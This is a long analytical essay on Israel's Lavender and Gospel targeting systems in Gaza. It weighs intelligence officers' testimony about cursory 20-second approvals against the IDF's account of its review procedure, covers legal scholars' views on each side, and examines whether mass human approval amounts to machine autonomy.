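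Eavesdropping could in principle solve both problems, because an analyst who recognises the target's voice in the house knows that the right man is there. If officers could listen until shortly before a strike, it is unclear why they hit so many houses when the target was absent. They may have listened only to some targets, since the tracking lists included thousands of people and one source told Abraham that junior militants were not worth the time.

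### "Database" or "classifier"

The IDF calls Lavender a database and says that it generates no new intelligence that an analyst could not otherwise access. A database returns stored records that match a query, whereas a classifier gives a record a label or score that nobody entered, based on patterns learned from examples. The paper *Stop Saying "AI" (2026)* describes Lavender as ranking individuals by the inferred likelihood that they pose a threat, and says that Israel has played the system down by likening it to a glorified Excel sheet.

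A spreadsheet can rank people without machine learning. Suppose one combines five sources: intercepted calls, captured membership lists, informants' reports, payment records and chat groups. An analyst could count how many of the five mention each man and sort the names by that number. If the analyst counts a membership list as three points and a chat group as one, the spreadsheet has a scoring formula. It becomes a classifier in the ordinary sense when software works out those points from examples of known members, which is what Colonel Yoav's slides depict.

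Both descriptions of Lavender can also be true. It might be a database in which one column holds a rating that a separate model calculates. The IDF could then accurately say that Lavender cross-references existing sources, and the officers that it scored people. Even the claim about new intelligence would hold in a narrow sense, because an analyst could look up every call and contact behind a rating, although no team could do so for 2.3 million people.

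Some of the IDF's own wording suggests that Lavender sorts people. The IDF says that Lavender complements existing processes for identifying operatives and "distinguishing them from civilians", and that a person's inclusion in the database cannot be the sole basis for identifying him as a target. Inclusion would not help an analyst if everyone in Gaza were in the database. So either the IDF includes only people it already has some reason to suspect, which contradicts the officers' account, or the useful information is in a rating that the IDF's statement does not mention.

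Checking whether Lavender has an entry for a resident whom no analyst had ever suspected would settle much of this dispute. If the IDF's account is right, he should probably have no entry, whereas on the officers' account he almost certainly has one, with a score between 1 and 100.

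## What the intelligence officers said about human approval

In two reports by +972 Magazine and Local Call, intelligence officers described how people approved the targets that Gospel and Lavender proposed. The 2024 report on Lavender is far more detailed than the 2023 report on Gospel, and it is the source of the 20-second approval time that critics often cite.

### Gospel

Seven people from military intelligence and the air force spoke to +972 Magazine in 2023, but only one or two discussed how people checked Gospel's suggestions. A former intelligence officer said the system let the army run a "mass assassination factory", in which quantity mattered more than quality. The officer said somebody would look over the targets before each attack but did not need to spend much time on them. A source who had worked in the Targets Administrative Division said the staff prepared targets automatically,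 followed a checklist and had no time to look into any target deeply.

Neither gave a time per target, and it is not clear what was on the checklist. Ticking boxes can be real verification if the analyst has to confirm that two independent sources agree about a building, but not if he only has to confirm that the file contains an address and coordinates. The former officer may also never have approved a target in this war. The evidence of cursory approval is therefore much weaker for Gospel than for Lavender.

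The sources were clearer about the supply of targets. They said the air force ran out of targets of military value in both 2014 and 2021, after striking 100 to 200 a day for three weeks in the first war and ten days in the second. In 2023 the IDF struck about 430 a day for five weeks and still had more. One source credited Gospel, saying it could process data that "tens of thousands of intelligence officers" could not. Earlier that year, the official in charge of the target bank told The Jerusalem Post that the military could, for the first time, generate targets faster than it attacked them. If that was still true in the war, officers could have rejected doubtful nominations without the air force running out of targets.

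### Six officers and what each claim rests on

Abraham identifies five of his six witnesses by letter. A. and B. served in target operation rooms, and B. was a senior officer who had used Lavender himself. C. worked with various automated programs. D., like B., was called up immediately after 7 October. Abraham describes E. only as an intelligence source. He attributes other remarks to "one source" or "another source", who may be some of the same people, so readers can't tell how many officers made a claim unless he gives the number.

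| Claim | Who made it, according to Abraham |
|---|---|
| Lavender played a central role in the bombing, especially early in the war | All six |
| The attack of 7 October greatly influenced how the army bombed | All six |
| Lavender marked some 37,000 people | Four |
| The army used only unguided bombs against junior operatives marked by Lavender | Three |
| The army bombed a home while the target was elsewhere | Three |
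| The army fixed in advance how many civilians a strike on a junior operative could kill | Two |
| Approving a target took about 20 seconds | One (B.) |
| An officer added about 1,200 people to the tracking systems on his own initiative | One |
| The army gave general permission to adopt Lavender's lists | "Sources", no number given |
| Officers only had to check that the target was male | B. and other "sources", no number given |

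The best-known figure in the debate, 20 seconds, is one intelligence officer's estimate of how long he spent on each target. Some later coverage makes it sound as if more than one officer reported it. Arab News' *How Israel’s use of AI in Gaza has transformed warfare*, for example, attributes it to "sources".

The general permission matters more than the 20-second figure. If the army gave it, an officer who spent ten minutes on each name was doing more than his orders required, and a colleague could approve the same names almost at once. The claim is also better supported. Abraham attributes it to his sources as a group, and several of the officers' other remarks make sense only if they had this permission. For example, C. said that with junior targets the "only question" was whether the expected civilian deaths allowed an attack on the building.

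### The permission to adopt Lavender's lists

According to Abraham, the army decided after 7 October to treat every member of Hamas's military wing as a human target, whatever his rank. A list that used to contain a few dozen senior men could now run to tens of thousands, too many for officers to research each one as they had before. B. said the people in charge wanted to be able to attack junior operatives "automatically".

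The change took a few weeks. In the first two weeks, officers entered several thousand people into Where's Daddy? and other tracking programs. These included all of Hamas's anti-tank operatives, all members of its elite force, the Nukhba, and anyone who had crossed into Israel on 7 October. B. remembers that at first officers still checked whether Lavender had made a mistake.

About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff manually checked a random sample of several hundred people Lavender had selected. They judged the system right about 90 percent of the time, and the army authorised its general use. From then on, the sources said, if Lavender identified a man as a Hamas militant, officers were in effect supposed to treat that as an order. They did not have to find out why the software had selected him or examine the raw intelligence about him.

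The sample check is the best evidence in the officers' account that somebody took accuracy seriously, but it could only show roughly how many names on the list were wrong, not which ones. One source said that under the protocol, an officer who didn't know whether the machine was right about a particular man still knew that "statistically it's fine". To spare the men Lavender had listed by mistake, someone would have had to check each name.

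Another source defended the practice. He thought verifying the information was worth an officer's time only if the target was a senior commander. He argued that there was no time in war to incriminate everyone, so the army had to accept the machine's margin of error and the risk of attacking people by mistake. Rationing time this way makes sense if the danger is that a militant escapes, because a senior militant matters more. It works badly if the danger is mistaken identity, because a civilian is still a civilian whether Lavender wrongly lists him as a junior militant or a battalion commander, and killing him at home puts his family in the same danger.

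### From a rating to a strike

The officers' accounts, taken together, describe roughly this route for a junior operative in the weeks after the army gave its permission:

1. Lavender gives a man a rating above the cut-off, and his name goes on the list.
2. An officer checks that the target is male, which he can do by listening to a voice. The army assumed that Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad had no women in their military wings, so a woman's voice meant that the machine had probably made a mistake.
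3. An officer copies the name into a tracking program. One source called this "broad hunting", because officers entered hundreds of people and waited to see whom they could kill.
4. The program alerts an officer when the man seems to be at home, and the officer marks the house for bombing.
5. Software estimates how many civilians are inside. It starts with the number of residents before the war and reduces it by the share of the neighbourhood that has supposedly left, so a house of ten in a half-empty district counts as five. The army compares the estimate with the limit in force at the time.
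6. The army chooses a bomb. If the man lives in a high-rise, it may leave him alone, because it does not want to spend an expensive precision bomb on him.
7. The air force bombs the house, sometimes hours later.
8. The air force reports whether the building was destroyed, and the officers move on to the next target.

People act at most of these steps, but they check whether the target is the right man only at the second, and roughly half of Gaza's population would pass that check. Opinio Juris' *Lavender Unveiled* (2024), a legal commentary, criticises the check as superficial. The later steps concern where the man is, who lives with him and which bomb to use, so on this account nobody checked his identity more carefully after the hurried check. The sources said there was no mechanism to catch the mistake when Lavender marked a civilian man.

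B. said that once he had checked that the target was a man, there was permission to bomb him "subject to an examination of collateral damage". That examination also seems to have involved little human judgement. According to the sources, intelligence staff no longer watched houses to check the software's estimates, as they had in earlier wars, and some of the estimates were not whole numbers. One source remembered bombing a house without knowing that several families were hiding in it. The officers interviewed in 2023 had said that the army knew how many civilians a strike on a home was likely to kill. Both accounts can be true, since a target file can contain a precise number that nobody has verified.

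Checks on a target's location varied. One source said officers sometimes confirmed it again before a strike, and at other times settled for knowing that he had been in the house within the last few hours. Another said officers once understood that a target was at home at 8 p.m., and the air force bombed the house at 3 a.m. By then the man had moved to another house with his family, and two other families with children were in the building. The source said he wanted to be interviewed because of this incident.

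In earlier wars, intelligence staff checked after an assassination whether the target was dead and how many civilians had died with him, partly by listening to relatives' phone calls. The sources said the army dropped this check for the junior operatives Lavender had marked, to save time. That also removed the officers' main chance to discover mistakes, so they could have kept approving the wrong men for weeks without knowing it.

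The witnesses were intelligence officers and may not have seen everything a commander considered before a strike. But A. and B. worked in the rooms where officers prepared the attacks, and another source claimed to have "personally authorized" the bombing of hundreds of private homes. If this source meant the final decision, at least one intelligence officer was making decisions that the IDF says belong to operational commanders. If the source meant only the intelligence approval, a commander still had to decide on each of those strikes, and none of the six officers describes what that decision involved.

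### Pressure, grief and trust in the machine

B. told Abraham that he spent 20 seconds on each target and approved dozens a day. He said he had "zero added value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval", and that the process saved a lot of time. He attributed the automation to constant demand for more targets. He said superiors shouted at the officers to bring them more, and the officers got through the ones they had very quickly.

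Another source said that officers added more people to the tracking systems whenever the pace of assassinations dropped. The officer who added about 1,200 names on his own initiative said that it had made sense to him at the time, but that in retrospect it seemed a serious decision, and that such decisions were not made at high levels. He was not following a machine's instructions, but he was deciding how fast the army should attack and could hardly have considered each person he added.

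B. described a shortage of targets, but C. said nobody cared if an attack fell through, because another 36,000 targets were waiting. They may have been remembering different weeks, since the length of the list depended on the cut-off. On the days C. described, the army would have lost very little by rejecting every doubtful name.

Officers also cut corners in work that did not depend on Lavender's ratings. One source who spoke to +972 Magazine in 2023 said a senior intelligence officer told his staff after 7 October that the goal was to kill as many Hamas operatives as possible. The same source said the army sometimes shelled a wide area around a phone's rough location and killed civilians, often to avoid doing "a little more work" to locate the target. With these priorities, the army would probably have approved targets hastily whatever tool it used.

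All six of Abraham's witnesses said that the massacres and the kidnapping of hostages had greatly influenced the army's policy. B. remembered a painful and vindictive atmosphere, with people frustrated that they were not attacking enough. D. spoke of "hysteria in the professional ranks". A. and D. used the word "revenge", although D. stressed that nobody had explicitly told them it was the goal.

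B. said he had much more confidence in a statistical mechanism like Lavender than in a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. Everyone there, he said, had lost people on 7 October. "The machine did it coldly," he said. "And that made it easier."

B.'s argument for having Lavender draw up the list has merit. In October 2023 the alternative was an analyst who was grieving, exhausted and under orders to find thousands of targets, instead of working patiently on a few dozen as he had before the war. He might well have chosen worse targets than the software. But the argument doesn't explain why officers should not have checked the names. A reviewer who can only remove names cannot add an innocent man out of anger. At worst he approves everyone, which is what happened anyway according to B.

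RUSI suggests that automation bias and pressure both contributed to the hurried checks. B. describes both. He and his colleagues began by looking for mistakes, found that Lavender was right most of the time and stopped looking, which is a typical way for automation bias to develop. But he also says that this became the protocol, after which even an officer who distrusted Lavender was only required to check that the target was a man.

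### How long a fuller check would have taken

Several outside experts have concluded that there were too many targets to review properly. Asaf Lubin, a law professor and former Israeli intelligence analyst, told Arab News that it would be nearly impossible for a person to contribute anything meaningful in 20 seconds, and suggested that nobody could properly verify so many targets. An anonymous Israeli expert on military AI said in Middle East Eye's *Israel-Palestine war* that human review of every AI-generated target in Gaza was "not feasible at all". He added that the algorithm's conclusions are hard to check because they come without explanation. Opinio Juris was more open to the tools, arguing that they could be a useful start if the IDF employed enough analysts to examine each of the 37,000 people and each location that Gospel recommended.

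The number of analysts needed depends on how long each check takes. At 20 seconds each, one officer would need about 206 hours to check 37,000 names, or 26 eight-hour working days. At 30 minutes each, the same work would take 18,500 hours, or about 2,310 working days. A team of 100 officers could finish the shorter checks in about two hours and the longer ones in 23 working days. The 30-minute figure is arbitrary, and these calculations do not show how many people the IDF assigned to the work. The IDF also did not attack everyone on the list.

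The full list overstates how much checking was needed, because a military only has to check the people it is about to attack. The IDF struck about 430 targets a day early in the war, and many were tunnels, launchers and buildings that had nothing to do with Lavender. Even if all 430 had been people, checking each for half an hour would have taken 215 hours a day, which is the work of 27 officers on eight-hour shifts. The Targets Administrative Division alone has hundreds of officers and soldiers. The checks would not necessarily have delayed the strikes. In the case of the man who was at home at 8 p.m., officers had seven hours before the bombing.

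B.'s workload also suggests that he spent only 20 seconds on each person because the protocol required no more, not because he had too many names to review. If he approved 50 people a day at that rate, he spent less than 17 minutes a day on approvals. He surely had other duties, but a full eight-hour shift spent on the same 50 people would have allowed nearly ten minutes for each.

Even a half-hour check might have achieved little. According to B., Israel had not routinely tracked junior operatives before the war, so for many of the men on the list an analyst may have had no file to read, only the calls and contacts that had produced the rating. The Washington Post's sources described a pre-war rule requiring two pieces of human-derived intelligence for each prediction. Meeting it could have taken days for each man, or been impossible, so the experts are probably right that full verification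 was not feasible at that pace. The army could have left such men off the list until it knew more, but if the officers are right, it attacked them largely on the basis of the software's rating.

### What changed later in the war

By April 2024, the sources told Abraham, the army had stopped generating large numbers of junior targets to bomb in their homes. They said this was partly because of American pressure. The method had also become less useful because most homes in Gaza were damaged or destroyed and almost everyone had been displaced, so records linking a man to a family house were no longer a good guide to where he slept. E. thought the main reason was to save bombs, because the army feared a war with Hezbollah in the north. None of these explanations suggests that the army had lost confidence in how officers approved targets.

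Strikes on senior commanders continued. For senior operatives, a source said, officers still followed up to see whom a strike had killed.

The overall pace of bombing had fallen by then, which is consistent with the officers' account but doesn't prove it. Brumfiel (2023), in *Israel is using an AI system to find targets in Gaza*, reported that the air force had hit more than 3,500 sites in the two weeks after a truce ended on 1 December. That is about 250 a day, compared with 430 a day in the first five weeks, although the earlier figure may include strikes by other forces.

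The witnesses disagree about when the practice ended. E. said the massive bombing of junior militants took place only in the first week or two of the war. If so, it stopped at about the time when, according to the other sources, the army gave general permission to use Lavender's lists. Another source said officers entered everyone marked by Lavender into the tracking systems only a few weeks later, when Israeli brigades were already inside Gaza. This fits the date of the permission much better, and E. may have misremembered or seen only part of the campaign. Even if E. is wrong, the 20-second approvals could have continued for anywhere from a few weeks to about five months. None of the officers said whether the army ever withdrew the permission or had less use for it.

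## What the Israeli military and its defenders say

The officers who spoke to Abraham described intelligence work, and their accounts mostly stop before a commander decides to bomb. The IDF's defence rests largely on what happens after their accounts stop. Several specialists in the law of war, some of whom have worked on military targeting, accept all or part of that defence.

### The statements of April and June 2024

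In a written reply to the Guardian in April 2024, the IDF said the "system" the newspaper had asked about was "not a system, but simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence. It said this was not a list of confirmed operatives it could attack, and it rejected outright the claim that it had a policy of killing tens of thousands of people in their homes.

The IDF also said in its reply that the clear majority of its munitions were precision-guided, and that its policy of treating any member of an armed group as a lawful target had not changed during the war. The officers could accept both statements. Most munitions could be guided even if the army used unguided bombs against junior operatives. Junior operatives were also lawful targets before the war, but the army mostly chose not to hunt them at home then.

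A few days later the IDF spokesman Nadav Shoshani called Lavender a "mere database" similar to those in other militaries. Schrader (2024), in *Israel defends using AI database Lavender of alleged Hamas targets*, could not see what distinction Shoshani was drawing. Israel claims the right to attack any member of Hamas, so a database of members would in effect be a list of potential targets. The IDF's answer depends on the word "confirmed". An entry shows that the military holds information about a man, and an analyst must still establish that he belongs to the group. The distinction is real if analysts do that work.

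The IDF published its longer statement in June 2024 and last updated the page on 19 October 2026. The page now ends with questions and answers. The IDF's case rests on the procedure described earlier, in which an analyst, an intelligence officer and a separate commander must each agree, staff assess every strike individually, and no tool may be the sole basis for a target.

The IDF says it is "completely false" that the two tools autonomously select targets. But Abraham's sources never claimed that. They said people approved the names after hardly any checking, which the IDF could have permitted even if no software acted autonomously. The IDF answers them much more directly with its rule against relying on one tool. An officer who accepts a name from Lavender after listening for a male voice has no other evidence that the man is a militant, so the general permission the sources describe would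 have broken this rule.

### Why a quick check need not mean a quick decision to strike

Mimran and Dahan make the main argument for the defence in *Artificial Intelligence in the Battlefield* (2024). Tal Mimran is the former IDF legal adviser who spoke to The Washington Post, and Gal Dahan is a researcher at an Israeli policy centre. They call the process described in Abraham's article "a very preliminary one". They write that an intelligence officer's finding then goes to a target room, where legal and operational advisers, engineers and more senior intelligence officers revise the proposed target and sometimes reject it.

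An unnamed Israeli military source gave a similar account in JNS's *‘No strike was ever decided based on an algorithm’*, a September 2026 article about the film *NAZA*. He said planners who took no part in the intelligence work prepare the strike, and lawyers then review the plan and the intelligence. A commander can approve the strike, reject it or send it back, and may reconsider if new information arrives. He added that people at the start of the chain do not see that information. The IDF itself said the film's interviewees usually described only the initial intelligence stages, Fabian reports in *‘Distorted, misleading, and disingenuous’*.

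If this is right, B. could have felt like a stamp of approval without being the last person to check the target. He would have known how quickly he passed names on, but perhaps not how many someone else later removed. Defence officials quoted in Ynet's *IDF: Hundreds of Gaza targets rejected to protect civilians and hostages* say that such rejections happen, but they were speaking during an offensive in 2025, long after the weeks the officers described. Rejecting a target because civilians or hostages are nearby also doesn't show that anyone discovered a mistaken identity.

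Whether the target room rechecks the identifications affects how many civilians stay on the list. Suppose Lavender lists 100 people, ten of them civilians, and a hurried check removes one of the ten because she is a woman. If the target room goes back to the intelligence and finds six of the other nine mistakes, three civilians remain. If it accepts the identifications and considers only weapons, timing and the people nearby, it may still cancel some strikes, but it has no particular reason to spare the nine civilians.

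A proportionality assessment can make it harder to notice that a civilian has been mistaken for a militant. Planners who make this mistake count his death as part of the military advantage and leave it out of the expected civilian deaths, so the strike looks more justified than it is.

Defenders of the IDF give different accounts of this stage. Mimran and Dahan say that legal advisers verify the factual claims about a target and the legality of attacking it. Michael Schmitt, a professor of international law who holds a post at the US military academy at West Point, describes a narrower review in the Lieber Institute's *The Gospel, Lavender, and the Law of Armed Conflict* (2024). He says at least one more senior intelligence officer evaluates the analyst's conclusion. A planning cell then decides whether and how to attack, considering urgency, the target's importance, available weapons, proportionality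 and precautions. He does not list re-examining the target's identity among the cell's tasks. The IDF says the wider process includes an assessment of distinction but does not explain whether anyone re-examines the underlying intelligence.

Christopher Elliott, a war crimes researcher writing for Opinio Juris, doubts that the lawyers had time for a careful review. The Israeli air force said it had hit 3,600 targets in the first 100 hours of its campaign, or 36 an hour. Mimran had accepted that the maximum number of lawyers on rotating duty was close to 50. Elliott assumes that about ten were available for targeting at any one time, after allowing for shifts, other work and lawyers not yet mobilised.

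Ten lawyers handling 36 targets an hour would have nearly 17 minutes for each, and 25 lawyers would have about 42. Both are far longer than 20 seconds, and the military had probably validated some of these targets before the war, so Elliott's numbers do not rule out a real legal check. Seventeen minutes is enough to read a file and question a gap in it, but probably far too little to investigate a man whose file contains almost no information about him.

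Cox, a former US military lawyer, replied to Elliott in the comments under the article. He had taken part in thousands of targeting reviews, and his concerns had several times averted civilian deaths. But he argued that having a lawyer review every file is a best practice when feasible, and that a military fighting on the scale of the war in Gaza cannot always do it. He also called it misguided to insist on a firewall between intelligence and operations staff, arguing that they make better decisions when they work closely together.

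Cox's points are reasonable in general, but they weaken the IDF's defence. If lawyers do not see every target, nobody can rely on legal review to catch what a 20-second check has missed. And the more closely the two staffs work together, the more likely intelligence officers are to know something about the later stages. A commander can still make his own decision in such an arrangement, but whether he does depends on how he uses the file.

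### How fused data could reduce mistakes

The IDF says Hamas has tens of thousands of militants and hides them and its military assets among civilians. Schmitt estimates that Hamas's armed wing, the Qassam Brigades, had 30,000 to 40,000 fighters when the war began, and that Islamic Jihad had a few thousand more. A list of 37,000 suspected militants is therefore not implausibly long, although it could still include people who were not militants.

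Finding even one militant may require information from many sources. In Schmitt's example, the military intercepts a call about a future rocket attack, made from the phone of a suspected Hamas member. An analyst queries Lavender and receives all the data collected on the man. An analyst searching by hand might miss a report that the phone has a new owner. Schmitt says that overlooked or misrouted intelligence can contribute significantly to targeting errors.

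Better information may also reduce harm to people near the target, as in Kochavi's account of the seven-storey building that stayed standing. Schmitt suggests that failing to use such tools could sometimes violate the duty to take feasible precautions.

One objection is that the software narrows what the analyst sees. Schmitt accepts this but argues that filtering out apparently irrelevant material leaves analysts more time for what matters. He adds that this benefit depends on the accuracy and reliability of the process that generates the output. Analysts cannot tell that the software wrongly filtered out information if they never see it.

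The strongest defence compares the software with people working by hand under the same pressure. The IDF (2025), replying to a New York Times article, stressed the "urgent imperative" of repelling an invasion by thousands of militants. Analysts would have been working in a hurry in October 2023 with or without Lavender. If they have only ten minutes for a target, they should spend them reading everything the military knows about him rather than searching for it. The IDF told The Washington Post, whose investigation the NZ Herald reprinted, that its tools had if anything "minimised collateral damage". Testing this claim would require comparing civilian deaths from strikes on targets that analysts found with the tools and strikes on targets they found without them.

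Blaise Misztal, whom Israeli military intelligence briefed in 2021, argues in The Jerusalem Post that the faster Israel finds and removes enemy capabilities, the shorter a war will be and the fewer people it will kill. This could justify a fast process even if that process makes somewhat more mistakes per strike. But the IDF was still starting new offensives in Gaza in 2025, so it is hard to see that the software shortened the war, and nobody knows how long the war would have lasted without it.

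Schmitt's example also differs from the officers' account in what first raises suspicion. His analyst already has an intercepted call and uses Lavender to gather more evidence about the caller. The officers say they started with names Lavender had selected and were not required to look for other evidence. The same software could support both practices, but an officer who looks no further than Lavender's list has no other evidence to weigh with its output.

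### How far the scholars support the IDF

Schmitt probably gives the fullest scholarly defence of the two systems. He says he has no first-hand knowledge of how the IDF uses them and bases his analysis on media reports, explanations of how people use the systems, his own experience and discussions with targeting experts. He defends a way of using the tools that he considers lawful and useful, but does not claim that every officer used them that way.

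He considers the criticism of the 20 seconds "somewhat isolated from the broader targeting context". He argues that judging a short review requires knowing how Lavender produced its output and what other people did afterwards. He also notes that an analyst may recognise a rocket launcher very quickly but need far more effort to establish that a person who is not currently fighting has taken part in hostilities. The men Lavender reportedly marked were mostly at home with their families when the air force bombed them, so they seem much closer to the harder case.

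Schmitt doubts that soldiers will usually defer to a machine. He writes that analysts may trust their own training too much and discount the software's output, and that commanders in particular dislike losing control of decisions. B., however, told Abraham that he trusted Lavender more than he would a grieving soldier. Schmitt also finds it "especially troubling" that some analysts, and perhaps decision-makers, reportedly accept whatever the systems generate.

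Mimran and Dahan also have more reservations than short summaries of their argument suggest. They call a 20-second check combined with a 10 percent error rate "alarming", if the reports are accurate. They think automation bias is hard to avoid in intense fighting, even though commanders may disregard the software. Their remedy is separate approval by another authority and a further examination in the target room, "without exceptions". They describe this as the IDF's existing process, so they would presumably object if the army had skipped it for junior operatives.

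Mimran, in *Artificial Intelligence in the Israel-Hamas War* (2026), concedes that rapid target suggestions can be seen as leaving too little room for human judgment, but answers that the standing procedure requires several steps to confirm that a target is military. His description closely follows the IDF's June 2024 statement, which he cites, so it is not independent evidence of what officers did. He also writes that an IDF commander must consider the underlying sensor data, imagery timestamps and intercepts. This would be a much stronger safeguard than the one the IDF describes, in which other staff present the intelligence to the decision-makers. It is also hard to reconcile with what two former senior officials told The Washington Post, which was that commanders' reports didn't show whether a finding came from an algorithm.

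One commentator moved away from the IDF's position as more reports appeared. In a piece for RUSI about Gospel, he urged caution about claims about the power and role of Israel's military AI. In a later piece there, he wrote that the reporting on Lavender had challenged many assumptions and concluded that Israel's use of AI in Gaza had been more about speed than accuracy.

Elliott thinks the IDF is right about how it designed the process and the officers are right about what people did after 7 October. Cox objects that Elliott takes anonymous testimony at face value, though such sources may be uninformed or biased. That warning about anonymous sources is fair, and it applies equally to the unnamed military source who described the approval stages to JNS.

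### Claims about rules and claims about conduct

Many of the IDF's statements concern the law or its own orders and do not conflict with the officers' testimony. Schmitt agrees with the IDF that using Gospel or Lavender is not inherently unlawful. The IDF is also right that proportionality in law depends on the information a commander had before a strike, so a high death toll does not by itself prove a violation.

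Other IDF statements describe what its analysts did. The IDF writes that an analyst "always" identifies the target, which is a claim about every target in the war. Elsewhere it writes only that its personnel are familiar with the procedure and "required" to follow it. A hundred careless approvals would not contradict the second statement, but they might contradict the first, depending on whether a 20-second check counts as identifying someone. The IDF does not say how long analysts spent on each target or how often they rejected Lavender's information. Elliott noticed that its April reply did not explicitly deny the 20-second figure.

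The two sides also disagree about what some orders meant. Officers said the army set in advance how many civilians it would allow a strike on a junior operative to kill. In its reply to *NAZA*, covered in Jewish Telegraphic Agency's *In its first detailed response to 'NAZA' documentary, IDF claims ‘fundamental errors’* (2026), the IDF said such numbers determine when the decision must go to a more senior commander, who can still refuse. The text of the October 2023 orders, and of any order on Lavender's lists, would help settle this. The June statement describes the intelligence regulations "in force", which may not be the ones that applied eight months earlier.

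### From "identifies" to "selects"

The Lieber Institute's *The IDF Introduces Artificial Intelligence to the Battlefield* (2023), by Mimran and Lior Weinstein, reported that senior Israeli officers had told the press about using AI to assist offensive decisions, including determining whether a target was military. After the reports on Lavender, the military became more guarded in describing its software.

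| Date | Who | What they said |
|---|---|---|
| February 2023 | Colonel Yoav of Unit 8200, quoted by Israel Defense | A system "knows how to locate dangerous people" from a list of people already incriminated |
| April 2024 | IDF, to the Guardian | No AI system "identifies terrorist operatives or tries to predict whether a person is a terrorist" |
| June 2024, updated October 2026 | IDF | The tools "do not autonomously select targets for attack" |
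| October 2026 | IDF, quoted by Fabian | AI "has never independently selected targets to strike" |

The April 2024 denial is much broader than the later ones. Software that rates people and passes the highest-rated names to an analyst would be consistent with the last two statements in the table, because the analyst still chooses. Such software would be very hard to reconcile with the April wording, as is the system Colonel Yoav described.

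The IDF's April denial and its later ones mean the same thing under its own definition of "identify". Its procedure uses the word for a trained analyst's finding that a person or object meets the legal definition of a target. Software that points the analyst towards a man has not identified him in this sense. The IDF can therefore say that Lavender complements "existing processes for identifying terror operatives" without admitting that the software identifies anybody.

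The word "predict" is more difficult. Schmitt writes that Lavender has no predictive function because it does not anticipate who might join a Palestinian armed group. But in statistics, a prediction can also be an estimate of something already true but unknown, such as whether a man belongs to Hamas today, and a rating from 1 to 100 would be a prediction of that kind. The April sentence is therefore consistent with the officers' account only if both verbs have narrow meanings that most Guardian readers would not have guessed.

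The change may have an innocent explanation. The Guardian had asked about a system that found operatives, while the June statement responded to claims that machines chose targets autonomously, and spokespeople tend to deny the latest accusation. Or the IDF may have realised that the April sentence went too far, since one of its own colonels had publicly described software that used examples to find people. The statement on its website does not repeat the denial that any system is used to predict whether a person is a terrorist.

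## The argument that mass approval amounts to autonomy

The IDF denies that Gospel and Lavender "autonomously select" targets. Whether that is true depends partly on what counts as selecting. An officer who approves a name in 20 seconds has selected a target in the sense that the attack could not go ahead without his approval. Critics argue that this approval does not count as selection, because he would have approved almost any name the software gave him.

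### The premises

Critics rarely spell the argument out step by step, but it runs roughly as follows:

1. Whether attacks are autonomous depends on who in fact selects the targets, not on who signs for them.
2. A reviewer who lacks time, information or real freedom to refuse does not select the target.
3. Mass nomination by Gospel and Lavender, combined with cursory approval, put Israeli officers in that position.
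4. So the machine selected the targets, and the attacks were autonomous whatever the officers' formal role was.

Premises 1 and 2 are conceptual. People can agree on everything that happened and still disagree about what "autonomous" and "select" should mean, so no IDF document could settle them. Premise 3 is factual, and the evidence for it is much better for Lavender than for Gospel. Someone who believes the IDF's account of its procedure can accept the first two premises but reject the conclusion.

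Even if the reviewer did not select the target, another person might have, so it doesn't follow that the machine did. An officer who knows a man's file thoroughly but has orders to approve him as a target is carrying out his superior's choice. An officer who is free to refuse but sees only a name and the software's rating has little else on which to base a decision, and only this second case clearly supports the claim that the machine selects.

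The argument therefore also needs the premise that nobody else chose the particular man either. This seems true on the officers' account, in which the army decided to attack every member of Hamas's military wing and set a cut-off, but nobody examined why a given man was above it. The IDF's defenders say that a target room and a commander later reviewed each man as a target. If they did so properly, the argument fails even if the first check took 20 seconds.

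### How far its proponents go

The blunt version of this argument appears mostly in commentary. A writer in Responsible Statecraft, for example, describes the humans in the loop as "laundering algorithmic decisions". The researchers and campaigners who have written most carefully about these systems make narrower claims, and none calls Lavender an autonomous weapon.

In *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), a briefing for UN talks that June, Human Rights Watch backs the Stop Killer Robots campaign's call for states to ensure that life-and-death decisions are not "de facto automated". It also wants the speed and scale of military systems to stay within what their users can mentally handle. It uses Lavender as its example of officers relying on a system's output without the time or information to make a human judgement. But it classifies Lavender and Gospel as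 "insight" tools, which draw inferences from data, and leaves autonomous weapons outside the briefing's scope. Its examples of autonomous weapons include Israel's Harpy and Skystriker, loitering munitions that wait over an area and then crash into a target. The briefing also attributes the 20-second checks to "intelligence officers" in general, although the figure in Abraham's article comes from one officer.

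Human Rights Watch adds that a military should not be able to excuse poor checks by citing time pressure it created. This is a good point, but it makes the machine's role look smaller, because if commanders chose a pace that left no time for review, the lack of review was a human decision.

Rosa Villar makes the most demanding version of this argument in *Beyond Anthropic's Red Line*, an Opinio Juris article from April 2026. The title refers to the AI company Anthropic, which had declined to let its language models run fully autonomous weapons. Villar thinks such a red line wrongly suggests that human authorisation is the main safeguard. She argues that some systems reduce the person's involvement to "nominal input", without any legal or moral reflection.

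She argues that the officer lacks the information he needs to assess a target. A civilian who takes a direct part in hostilities, for instance, loses his protection only while he is doing so, and judging this requires knowing what he did and in what circumstances. The software picks out features that correlate in its data and presents a finished target without that context. On this view, the officer's input would still be nominal even if he looked at the recommendation for half an hour.

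Villar concedes that decision-support systems do not fire weapons. She also exempts tools that only display information people have gathered, because their users can still judge who is a lawful target. The IDF says Lavender is a tool of this kind, so whether her argument applies to it depends on whether Lavender rates people. She probably goes too far in claiming that a system that generates targets prevents its users from understanding the context. Analysts can open the intercepted calls behind a recommendation, and the IDF's written procedure requires them to go back to the sources, although a finished recommendation makes it easy to skip this step.

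The legal scholars Marta Bo and Jessica Dorsey are more cautious. In a passage that Nadibaidze and colleagues quote, they write that AI can give the "(sometimes incorrect) impression" that it assists people rather than replacing them. The word "sometimes" limits the claim to certain uses of the software. They also describe a human tendency to act even when doing nothing would be better. This tendency matters for the freedom to refuse, because an officer with the right to reject a name may still feel that approving it is the normal thing to do.

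Assaad and Dorsey (2025), in *Designing Lawful Military AI*, attribute the problem mainly to how the IDF used Lavender and Gospel, not to the systems' design. Both systems could in principle pass the legal review that states are supposed to conduct before adopting a new weapon. At one point Assaad and Dorsey call decision-support systems "AI-enabled weapon systems", going further than most other proponents, but they still distinguish them from autonomous weapons.

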